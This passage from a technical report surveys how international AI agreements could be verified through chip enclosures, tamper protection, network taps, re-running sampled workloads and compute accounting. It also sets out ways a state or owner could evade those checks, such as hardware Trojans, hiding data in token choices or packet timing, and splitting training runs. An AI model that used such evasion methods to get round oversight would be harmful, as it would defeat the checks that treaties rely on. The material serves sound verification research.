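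**Supervised repair** requires fewer spares, but someone must check that the technicians only repair the server. The verifier would first have the enclosure erase its keys and switch off any destructive response. Technicians would then work on camera, and the verifier would inspect the new parts, record new reference measurements for the sensors and install new keys. Anyone who could forge the command that switches off the response could open an enclosure without triggering it, so the command should apply to one enclosure for a short time and require approval from more than one party.

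With 1,530 openings a year, verifiers would have to be in the data centre every day. Sealed trays would reduce this burden, because a technician could pull out a faulty tray, insert a sealed replacement and send the old one to a workshop where verifiers supervise all repairs. Enclosures around single chips need even less supervision, because an owner would usually replace a failed chip anyway.

Small enclosures are therefore better for repairs, and encrypted NVLink has made them more practical than they were when Petrie and Aarne wrote. A tray looks like a reasonable compromise for hardware that technicians have to service, although a faulty cable inside it still takes four accelerators out of use. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed. They list how often maintenance is needed, and how far owners could reduce it, among the main uncertainties for deployment.

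### New chips or existing ones

A manufacturer can design protection into a new chip, or someone can add it to existing chips. Integrated protection is more secure because signals that stay inside the silicon are harder to intercept. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, thieves can divert accelerators before the factory attaches it. Putting both on the same die prevents this. However, integration requires the manufacturer's help, and outsiders find it harder to audit a circuit spread through a proprietary chip.

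It is also slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years. They expect older chips to remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. Together these give the 3.7 to 7.9 years mentioned earlier, counted from when manufacturers start work.

The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use today would supply only about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years, even if owners kept them all running. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, this would take about five and a half years. The older chips would still work, so a verifier would have to track them or have them destroyed.

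Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted parts could be deployed within two to four years if they fit existing servers without much trouble. They would prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, because data for other servers has to pass through it and companies can already replace it. Amazon, for example, puts its own network cards in Nvidia's racks. But the 72 chips in a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. A guarantee processor on the card would miss most of a computation that fits inside one rack, unless it could also read the accelerators' memory.

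Nvidia's chips allow other devices to read their memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify the readings in transit. The version of Nvidia's confidential computing they examined also blocked such access, so an owner could not have used both without changes. A less disruptive option is to replace the small plug-in module that manages the server. The module is easier to swap than a network card, but it is not on the main data path, and an attacker could more easily feed it false information.

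Someone could also remove a retrofitted part altogether, so the part and the accelerator need to be sealed in the same enclosure. Retrofitting is therefore better for verifying past use, where inspectors can look for missing parts and broken enclosures, than for enforcing a limit against an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

### What exists in 2026

No company has shown a complete flexHEG on a current AI server. A small amount of philanthropic money funded most of the parts that exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants totalling $4.1 million, including $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That total would buy about 137 accelerators at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

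| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 |

The fund cautioned that some of these grants might not go ahead. Longterm Wiki, which collects records of grants, lists a separate $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for flexHEG prototypes at the company Saturn Data.

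*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. It tests a way to monitor an accelerator but doesn't show whether an enclosure can protect one. The essay, written in early 2026, found no active flexHEG projects and concluded that progress appeared to have stalled because the work is expensive and may not earn much.

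TamperSec makes enclosures that fit existing servers. In a hiring notice, the company said its product prevents changes as small as a nanometre to AI chips, but gave no test results. It was seeking engineers to design sensor layers and test them under heat and electromagnetic interference, and someone to find early customers.

**Earendil** grew out of the non-profit Atlas Computing. Miyazono (2025) said in *Atlas Computing updates* that the new company would write technical specifications and manufacturing recipes for security layers. According to the 2026 essay, Earendil is working on instant, irreversible destruction of hardware after tampering.

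The clearest published test on a GPU comes from *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. The speaker, Mehmet Sencan, tried several ways of destroying an Nvidia P100 with small commercial explosives, under licensed supervision. Some arrangements shattered the chip and others left it intact. Sencan calls the method suitable for immediate deployment, but the P100 dates from 2016 and the tests did not include a tamper sensor. Sencan also has yet to develop a container that people could ship and handle without a licence, and a data centre could hardly install the device without one. Only one of the successful tests placed the device inside a heatsink, and a liquid-cooled chip would need a different design.

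Larger programmes have only been proposed. Petrie and Aarne outline an effort costing $10 million to $100 million, in which adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI servers would take two to ten person-years. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a three-year public programme of about $30 million to build a mature prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic setting. IFP would consult chipmakers and data-centre companies throughout, but leave much of the detailed work on energy costs and maintenance until after the prototype. That order is risky because a prototype that works on a test bench may have a boundary that prevents technicians from cooling or repairing the server.

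## Verification when neither side trusts the other's chips

An enclosure protects a chip only after someone closes it. If the designer or the factory has already hidden a weakness in the chip, even a perfect enclosure leaves it in place and makes it harder for inspectors to find. This matters most for a treaty between rivals, because each would have to rely on chips that the other side's companies may have designed or made.

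Researchers have proposed several ways to make such chips trustworthy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya proposes guarding the building instead of relying on the chips. Cankaya wrote this working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### Tampering before delivery

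A hardware Trojan is a change that an attacker hides in a circuit to exploit later. It might make a licence check accept a second, secret key, or make the random numbers used to generate a signing key easy to guess. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed such threats from design to manufacture and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

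*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites three examples from that survey, none of which an update can repair after delivery. A supplier can sell the designer a ready-made circuit block with a hidden function, a factory can alter the doping (the impurities that control how silicon conducts), and a packaging company can substitute a different die.

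Changes to the doping are especially hard to find. Cankaya cites researchers who made a Trojan this way without adding gates or changing the layout, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, cites work suggesting that examiners could find another kind of Trojan, which uses a small analogue circuit, by taking apart selected areas of the chip.

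Ordinary testing does little to reveal hidden changes to a chip. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), standard acceptance tests miss changes that leave a chip's normal outputs intact, and more thorough methods can be used only on small samples. If a hardware Trojan is triggered by one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random 64-bit numbers a second would need about 585 years on average to trigger it.

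A dishonest designer could also misuse the key that approves new firmware. The designer normally holds this key, so the parties would have to revoke it and transfer the authority to someone else. The designer could also understate a chip's speed. An owner who knew the true speed could then finish the declared work early and do secret work while the verifier thought the declared work was still running.

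A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people would notice a change to the design of an existing chip, because the manufacturer's software requires several approvals. This would make secret changes difficult inside a normal company, but it protects better against a rogue employee than against a government that has enlisted the company's managers.

### Open designs and destroyed samples

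One remedy is to publish the design of the security circuits and let experts from both sides examine it. Open-source roots of trust already exist, and a small design might be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. But publication does not show that the factory followed the published design. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier must check that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip, because it could be a decoy.

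To check the factory's work, inspectors can choose finished chips at random and destroy them by removing one layer at a time, imaging each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the published layout. They then have to confirm that the layout matches the circuit design and that the design contains no back door.

Imaging a chip layer by layer is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and imaging them all at once. Assuming each accelerator costs $30,000, imaging all 100 layers this way would use up $3 million worth of chips, not counting the microscopes. Examining only the security circuits would be cheaper, but would miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip that could read the same data.

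In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished, cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Destroying one chip gives no certainty about the chips that remain in use, and random sampling is likely to miss a single bad chip, just as it is likely to miss a single broken seal.

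Inspectors could therefore watch production as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras, staff interviews and continuous monitoring in chip factories, and estimates that states could arrange this in less than a year. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several methods, applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips, and having neutral organisations carry out the checks. Chipmakers would still have to let outsiders see some of their most valuable trade secrets.

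### Programmable logic and several makers

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the buyer configures after delivery. The manufacturer therefore cannot know which part will hold a key or check a licence. If the buyer arranges the circuit differently on each device, a Trojan in a fixed position will affect different functions, often unimportant ones.

Some parts of an FPGA are the same in every device, including the circuit that loads the configuration, so a Trojan there could still work. The software that turns a design into a configuration could also insert a Trojan. Because FPGAs are much less efficient than dedicated chips at the arithmetic AI needs, they could replace a guarantee processor or a monitoring device but not an accelerator.

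The parties can also give the same inputs to processors from several makers and accept a result only if the outputs match. Petrie and Aarne's three guarantee processors, described earlier, are an example. A Trojan in one processor can then block a result but cannot falsify it. This protection fails if the processors share a flaw, which could happen if their makers used the same factory or bought the same circuit block. Cankaya cites an earlier prototype designed to compare processors of different types, but its builders used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so they could not test whether diversity helps.

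Comparing results is harder for AI workloads because two chips can produce different results even when neither has been tampered with. Processors round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits will calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it works from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies can eventually change a word in a model's answer.

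Two recent papers approach this problem differently. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs models using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The system gave identical results on different hardware, but the owner would have to adopt it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an earlier paper of Cankaya's, describes a method that leaves the owner's software largely unchanged and imitates an Nvidia chip's rounding on another processor, which may be very slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues in 2025 that emulating AI chips costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using them, which would limit the method to very small samples.

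### Giving up on a shared chip

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to developing AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own computers, and both inspect a few simple parts that contain no computing logic.

| Step | What happens | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers | Both sides inspect the cabling and optical parts |
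| Hash | The tap hashes each batch of traffic and sends out only the signed hashes | The owner gets a copy of the hashes and recalculates them |
| Forward | The owner's equipment resends the hashes, removing any signal hidden in their timing or light | The verifier's tap compares what it sent with what the owner forwarded |
| Store | The owner keeps the original traffic and a list of what it contains | The traffic must still match the hashes when the verifier asks for it |
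| Challenge | The verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching traffic to an isolated room in the data centre | The owner monitors the verifier's one-way link into the room |
| Re-run | Computers trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party repeat the work | A verdict leaves the room only if all the computers agree |

Suppose a treaty bans a certain model, and the owner uses it anyway but records its answers as coming from an approved model. The verifier already has hashes of the real traffic, so the owner can't swap in harmless traffic later. If the verifier picks a hash that covers one of the mislabeled answers, the computers in the room will run the approved model on the same question and get a different answer.

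The optical splitters that copy the signals can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light passes into both, and an inspector can check one under a microscope. A tap is more complicated, but the owner does not have to trust it, because if the verifier has designed it to leak secrets, its output will differ from the hashes the owner calculated.

The verifier's most trusted computer may be too simple to run a large model. In that case, it can send the model's input to an ordinary accelerator that nobody trusts, but withhold the output the owner recorded. A malicious accelerator then can't pass the check by simply copying that output.

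A failed check does not always prove cheating. An owner who cannot produce traffic that matches a hash fails the challenge outright. But if the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the computers in the room disagree, the parties must also investigate, and the room releases no verdict in the meantime. Cankaya leaves the procedure for those investigations to be settled politically.

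### Hiding results in permitted traffic

The taps in this design sit on the connections between a group of servers and the outside world, so they do not directly observe a secret computation inside. They are meant to stop the owner from getting useful results out. The owner might try to hide those results in ordinary traffic, for example in unused packet fields, in the timing or order of packets, or in a model's choice of words.

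Cankaya and colleagues would add a device called an active warden, which overwrites unused packet fields and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random values for security, but a side that chose those values alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two bit by bit using XOR. If the owner picks 0101 and the verifier picks 1100, the result is 1001, which neither side could have predicted.

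The words a model produces are harder to control. If the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences, the owner can make deliberate choices within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

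At that rate, an owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This estimate assumes the data centre runs at full capacity and the owner controls every answer, but even 1% of the rate would get the model out in less than eight months. Re-running the work exactly would remove the tolerance and nearly close this channel, so the scheme depends heavily on the methods for reproducing results.

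The owner could also send hidden messages by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer stops. This would carry only about a thousand bits a day, too little to send a model but enough for a short message. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, which are harder to stop because users can send almost anything.

### Guards in place of enclosures

Cankaya thinks full assurance against tampering is unlikely soon, and may never be possible. The verifier would have to show that a highly capable state cannot tamper with the chips, without knowing everything that state can do. In nuclear arms control, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Seals and physically unclonable functions can still be part of the system,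 but never its only protection.

People and sensors have to make up the difference:

| Level of checking | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch; the cabling of taps and sensors; radio signals and sound from the servers; the outer perimeter |
| Random inspection | Optical parts, sensors, seals, and the origin of each device |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Any processor that the side relying on it did not make and assemble at home; the other side's software, unless someone can formally verify it |

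A country without its own chip factories could not meet the requirement in the last row and would have to rely on an ally's chips.

Guards also have to stop the owner from communicating with the servers by other routes, such as radio or the power cables. Cankaya recommends jamming and power-line filters, and aims to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits a second, since eliminating them is much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years.

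The isolated room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers handle the owner's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, which makes it much easier to guard than the rest of the data centre.

A government could bribe or recruit inspectors, so Cankaya suggests teams with varied backgrounds whose members watch one another. Enclosures don't carry this risk, but the owner can study one for months. In a guarded building, an owner who tampers in secret has to get past people and cameras, and risks exposure on every attempt.

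Cankaya's target is for the verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Nobody has yet priced a complete system, including guards and inspectors.

### Which layers survive if chip security fails

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Only one layer depends on security features built into the AI chips.

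| Layer | Survives if the AI chips' security fails? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | No | |
| Network taps | Yes | Sound taps, readable traffic and no hidden connections |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Yes | Sound sensors, good estimates of the power each task needs, and trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Staff who know about the cheating and are willing to report it |
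| Interviews with staff | Yes | Accomplices who cannot lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Yes | Agencies able to find what a state is hiding |

The on-chip layer could show most precisely what a chip did. But Baker and colleagues expect current chips to be insecure, partly because chipmakers favour speed over security. Intel reported that researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped roughly four million accelerators in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

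Some of the five surviving layers could fail together, so they may be less safe than they sound. Taps and analogue sensors both require trusted computers to analyse their data, and both fail if guards let someone tamper with the equipment. The last three layers depend largely on people, so a state that limits the cheating to a few loyal employees weakens all three. Baker and colleagues count 529 listed contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, but warn that there will be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI takes over more of the work.

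Chip security can also make the taps less useful. Encrypted traffic collected by a tap reveals little unless the computers in the isolated room later receive the keys. Encrypting the connections between chips makes small enclosures more practical, but it also makes monitoring inside a data centre harder. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys under tight restrictions or turning confidential computing off during normal operation.

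Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Most of the agreements they consider verifiable today resemble older ones, such as those to pool resources for a shared project. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This suggests that systems like Cankaya's are feasible, but not that states could start using one now.

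One proposed approach uses existing confidential computing, and another uses new network hardware. Both assume that the parties inspect all the hardware together and then monitor it continuously, so even the confidential computing approach, which relies on chip security, needs a guarded building. Harack and colleagues think that some off-chip devices might take only several months to design and install, compared with years for new on-chip features.

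They would re-check the samples in a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. Cankaya prefers a room in each of the owner's data centres, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. A single neutral site would be easier to guard than dozens of rooms, but owners would have to send confidential data there.

### Refused access and hidden sites

A state may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres, especially those that its military or intelligence agencies use. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment. They also propose research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to a secret location. Monitoring would then have to continue without revealing where the containers were.

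If the owner expels the guards, the accelerators keep working, so guarding the building can substitute for tamper-evident chips but not for chips that disable themselves.

Hidden data centres are a bigger gap, because taps and guards cover only the sites that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will exploit the weakest part of the system, so perfect monitoring at declared sites achieves little if a state can run thousands of chips elsewhere.

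One proposal is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This looks feasible for new chips because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. Chips already sold are harder to trace. A chip that stops working without a valid licence would help here because, unlike guards, the restriction would still apply in a data centre that inspectors never found.

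A mismatched result, like a broken seal, can have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before relying on it, so that they know which errors are normal. But a dishonest owner can also build a copy of the system and practise attacks on it in secret.

### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several parts of the system separately, but nobody has demonstrated all of them together in a working data centre.

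| Part | Result so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tap with an active warden | Software simulation at about 39 megabits a second | Hardware for a typical 100-gigabit link, about 2,600 times faster |
| Active warden alone | Reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits a second | A version with its logic fixed in an FPGA |
| Exact re-running | Emulation that reproduces the results of Qwen3 4B, a small language model | Greater speed and larger models |
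| Memory wiping | First experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design | Tests against an owner who tries to cheat |

To wipe a server's memory, the verifier fills it with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces back within a strict time limit. If the server returns them in time, it has little room left for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

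Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's work broke the rules. But the method does not yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding, and proofs for larger models would take longer.

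The University of Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expects to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support proof-of-concept systems later. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months. The first test could use one AI server, one tap and one computer to re-run samples. It would show whether the taps and re-runs work at realistic speeds, but guards and sensors would have to be tested separately in a full-sized data centre.

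## Is tampering the main technical obstacle?

In January 2024, CNAS said the primary technical challenge for governable chips was adequate hardware security, "particularly for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing". Two years later, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reached the same conclusion about preventing, revealing and reacting to tampering. The essay is not fully independent support, because it takes its main forecast from CNAS.

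Other researchers take tampering seriously without putting it first. O'Gara and colleagues call robust anti-tamper techniques essential, but discuss them alongside privacy, cost, lead time and adaptability, and do not rank these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not include tampering among its core difficulties, which are more efficient algorithms, training spread across many sites, identifying what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it, and new threats from highly capable AI. It does add that chips probably need better protection before anyone can rely on them to report their own location.

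The claim that tampering is the main technical obstacle is strongest for operating licences and location checks, because the other engineering they need is fairly simple and tampering by the owner is a central threat to both. It is weaker for rules about what developers may train, because even a perfectly protected chip would need some way to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. Protecting new chips also does not help a verifier find old ones that a state is hiding.

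### The argument and its premises

The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. Everything a chip reports or enforces depends on a protected key, unaltered logic, or both.
2. The owner has unlimited physical access to the chip.
3. Chipmakers do not design today's AI chips to withstand such an owner.
4. Most of the other functions that governable chips need already exist.

If all four are true, tamper protection is the main thing that engineers still have to develop.

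Verifiers can use evidence other than a chip's reports, which depend on its key and logic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include verification functions on the chip. Tampering with chips is therefore an obstacle to one group of methods, which a verifier can combine with others or do without.

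The owner's access to the chip is also partly a political choice. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and firmware checks. But Shavit argues that most hardware attacks cause damage that is hard to hide from an inspector, who needs to find only one altered chip from each large training run. This is too optimistic about some attacks, since a brief voltage disturbance can defeat a firmware check without damaging anything. Guards and cameras, as in Cankaya's design, would make such attacks harder by limiting what the owner can do unobserved. But a state that refuses to admit inspectors regains unlimited access to the chips.

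There is strong evidence that today's chips are inadequate. Ansari quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and listed its compatibility with modern accelerators as an unsolved problem. Later experiments with covers, radio sensors and destructive triggers have tested parts of a solution, but not a complete, protected accelerator.

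How far today's chips fall short depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three groups:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Ansari's standard for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reports | Modified firmware, disguised work, flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than compliance |
| Well-funded non-state group | Power measurements and voltage disturbances, using equipment on the market | Cheating costs more than compliance |
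| State | Circuit editing in a laboratory, or a back door planted during design or manufacture | Tampering leaves evidence |

Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop most of the first group. The second group is a problem for small security circuits. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's security blocks leave enough room for disturbance detectors and for the random masking that hides keys from power measurements. Ansari expects that states would find laboratory attacks impractical on thousands of chips, and considers a back door that spreads through a whole production run the more serious threat.

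If Ansari is right, engineers do not have to make chips tamper-proof, and tampering is a much smaller obstacle. But this depends on physical attacks remaining hard to repeat from chip to chip. The 2025 attacks on server processors, which needed less than $1,000 of equipment, show that a state may not always have to edit circuits one chip at a time.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets a far stricter standard, under which even highly sophisticated physical tampering must not provide a technically viable way around the chip's checks. The two standards fit different purposes, since the memo's chips would enforce rules themselves, while Ansari wants evidence that inspectors can use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect flexHEGs to have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. The attacker there is a state, so a design good enough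 for domestic regulation would not be enough where flexHEGs are most needed.

### How much already exists

Operating licences best support the claim that only tamper protection is missing. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie thought the changes were probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

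Sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure in a firmware licensing scheme, so Petrie later proposed spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip. That design requires new silicon, which takes years. The licence does much the same thing in both designs, and most of the extra time goes into making it harder to bypass.

Other functions are less mature. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists, and "near-term" means engineers can build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to implementation. The scale measures maturity, so a low rating can have causes other than tampering. The table lists eight mechanisms from the two lowest categories.

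| Mechanism | Rating | What is missing, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counters for operations | Requires R&D | A prototype; firmware can access today's counters |
| Workload attestation | Requires R&D | Support for large clusters, and protection against leaks |
| Proof of training, in which a verifier re-runs parts of a recorded training run | Requires R&D | Efficient protocols with proven security |
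| FlexHEG reports | Requires R&D | Strong physical security |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a state | Requires R&D | Protection against an attacker with physical access |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | Years of hardware development |
| Training runs that several parties must approve | Speculative | Key management, and a rule for parties that do not respond |
| On-chip limits on networking | Speculative | Suitable chips; new training methods also need less bandwidth |

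Vulnerability to physical attack is the main gap for flexHEG reports and remote attestation, and part of the problem for counters, workload attestation and off-switches. It has little to do with the slow progress on proof of training or multi-party approval. Some of the entries are also out of date. For example, Nvidia's newer systems extend confidential computing to a whole rack, although that does not stop physical attacks.

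CNAS was more optimistic about these other functions. It found that current AI chips had some of the necessary components and that "moderate development effort" could probably close the gaps. That estimate is reasonable for a security module that checks firmware and licences, the core of CNAS's design, but harder to defend for a chip that has to prove what its owner trained.

### Conflicting forecasts

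The published forecasts measure different things, which partly explains why they differ so much.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* | Licensing through firmware | 3 to 6 months |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Design and testing of one flexHEG version, before retrofitting | Under 2 years |
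| CNAS | Adequate hardware security, developed by leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| Ansari, citing CNAS | The same development, plus 4 years for wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, citing a CNAS table | Full tamper-proofing, before deployment | 4 to 8 years |

The last three rows are all based on the same CNAS report. CNAS's summary gives 18 months to four years for "adequate" security. The essay describes the CNAS table as giving separate times for minimal and ideal solutions, so the essay's figure of four to eight years probably refers to a stricter standard.

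Alternatively, the longer figure may already include deployment, since Ansari's total also ends at eight years. The lower ends match poorly, because Ansari's total starts at five and a half years instead of four. If the longer figure does include deployment, the essay counts it twice, because it adds another three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres.

After subtracting about a year for progress since 2024, the essay concludes that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between about 2032 and 2037. Retrofitted, tamper-evident hardware combined with inspections could be ready three or four years sooner, between 2029 and 2033. Both ranges assume substantial funding and help from chipmakers, and the essay adds roughly a year if companies wait for governments to draft a policy first.

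Almost three years have passed since CNAS published its estimate, and no leading chip firm has shown a chip with this level of protection. The estimate could still be right, because it assumed dedicated work by those firms, and according to the essay they have not led the work on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing so far. Chipmakers may therefore lack a reason to start as much as they lack a technical solution.

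### Recognising forbidden work

A secure counter could prove that a group of chips performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but not whether those operations trained a banned model or answered customers' questions. To enforce a rule about training, the verifier also has to know what the operations were for.

Software can classify computing jobs by their power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so 84% of its alarms will be false. The 95% figure also comes from owners who were not trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise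 their work. A treaty would also have to separate forbidden training from permitted training, which is harder still.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to avoid classifying everything, called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks enough of it to show that too little computing remains unexplained for a violation. If *N* chips each perform *r* useful operations a second for *T* seconds, and a fraction *u* of that work is unexplained, the owner has to show that

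*u*·*N*·*r*·*T* < *C*,

where *C* is the number of operations that would break the rule.

If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they can perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. With a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, the owner must account for almost 97% of that work. The share rises to 99.7% with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, the strictest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Secure counters would make this easier because the verifier could trust the totals, but somebody would still have to check that the entries in the register were true, for instance by re-running a sample.

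An owner can also evade a limit without lying about any single job. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> each. Each job would stay below a limit of 10<sup>23</sup>, so a verifier would have to recognise that they belonged together. A developer could also train a model above the limit, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. If the rule covers only released models, this would evade it even if every chip involved reported accurately. Fixing this requires a better rule, because stronger enclosures would make no difference.

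Another way around the classification problem is to make forbidden work impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The authors think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. At the speed assumed above, one group would take more than six years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

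The limit fails if groups can train together over slow links. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the machines in one run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The verifier must also ensure that nobody adds a faster cable. Seals and cameras may be enough for that, so this approach replaces a difficult tampering problem inside the chip with a simpler one outside it.

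### Chips that nobody is monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They conclude that as facilities get smaller, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

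The table combines their findings with the speed assumed above. Facility size is in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Facility size | Power | How easy it is to find | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
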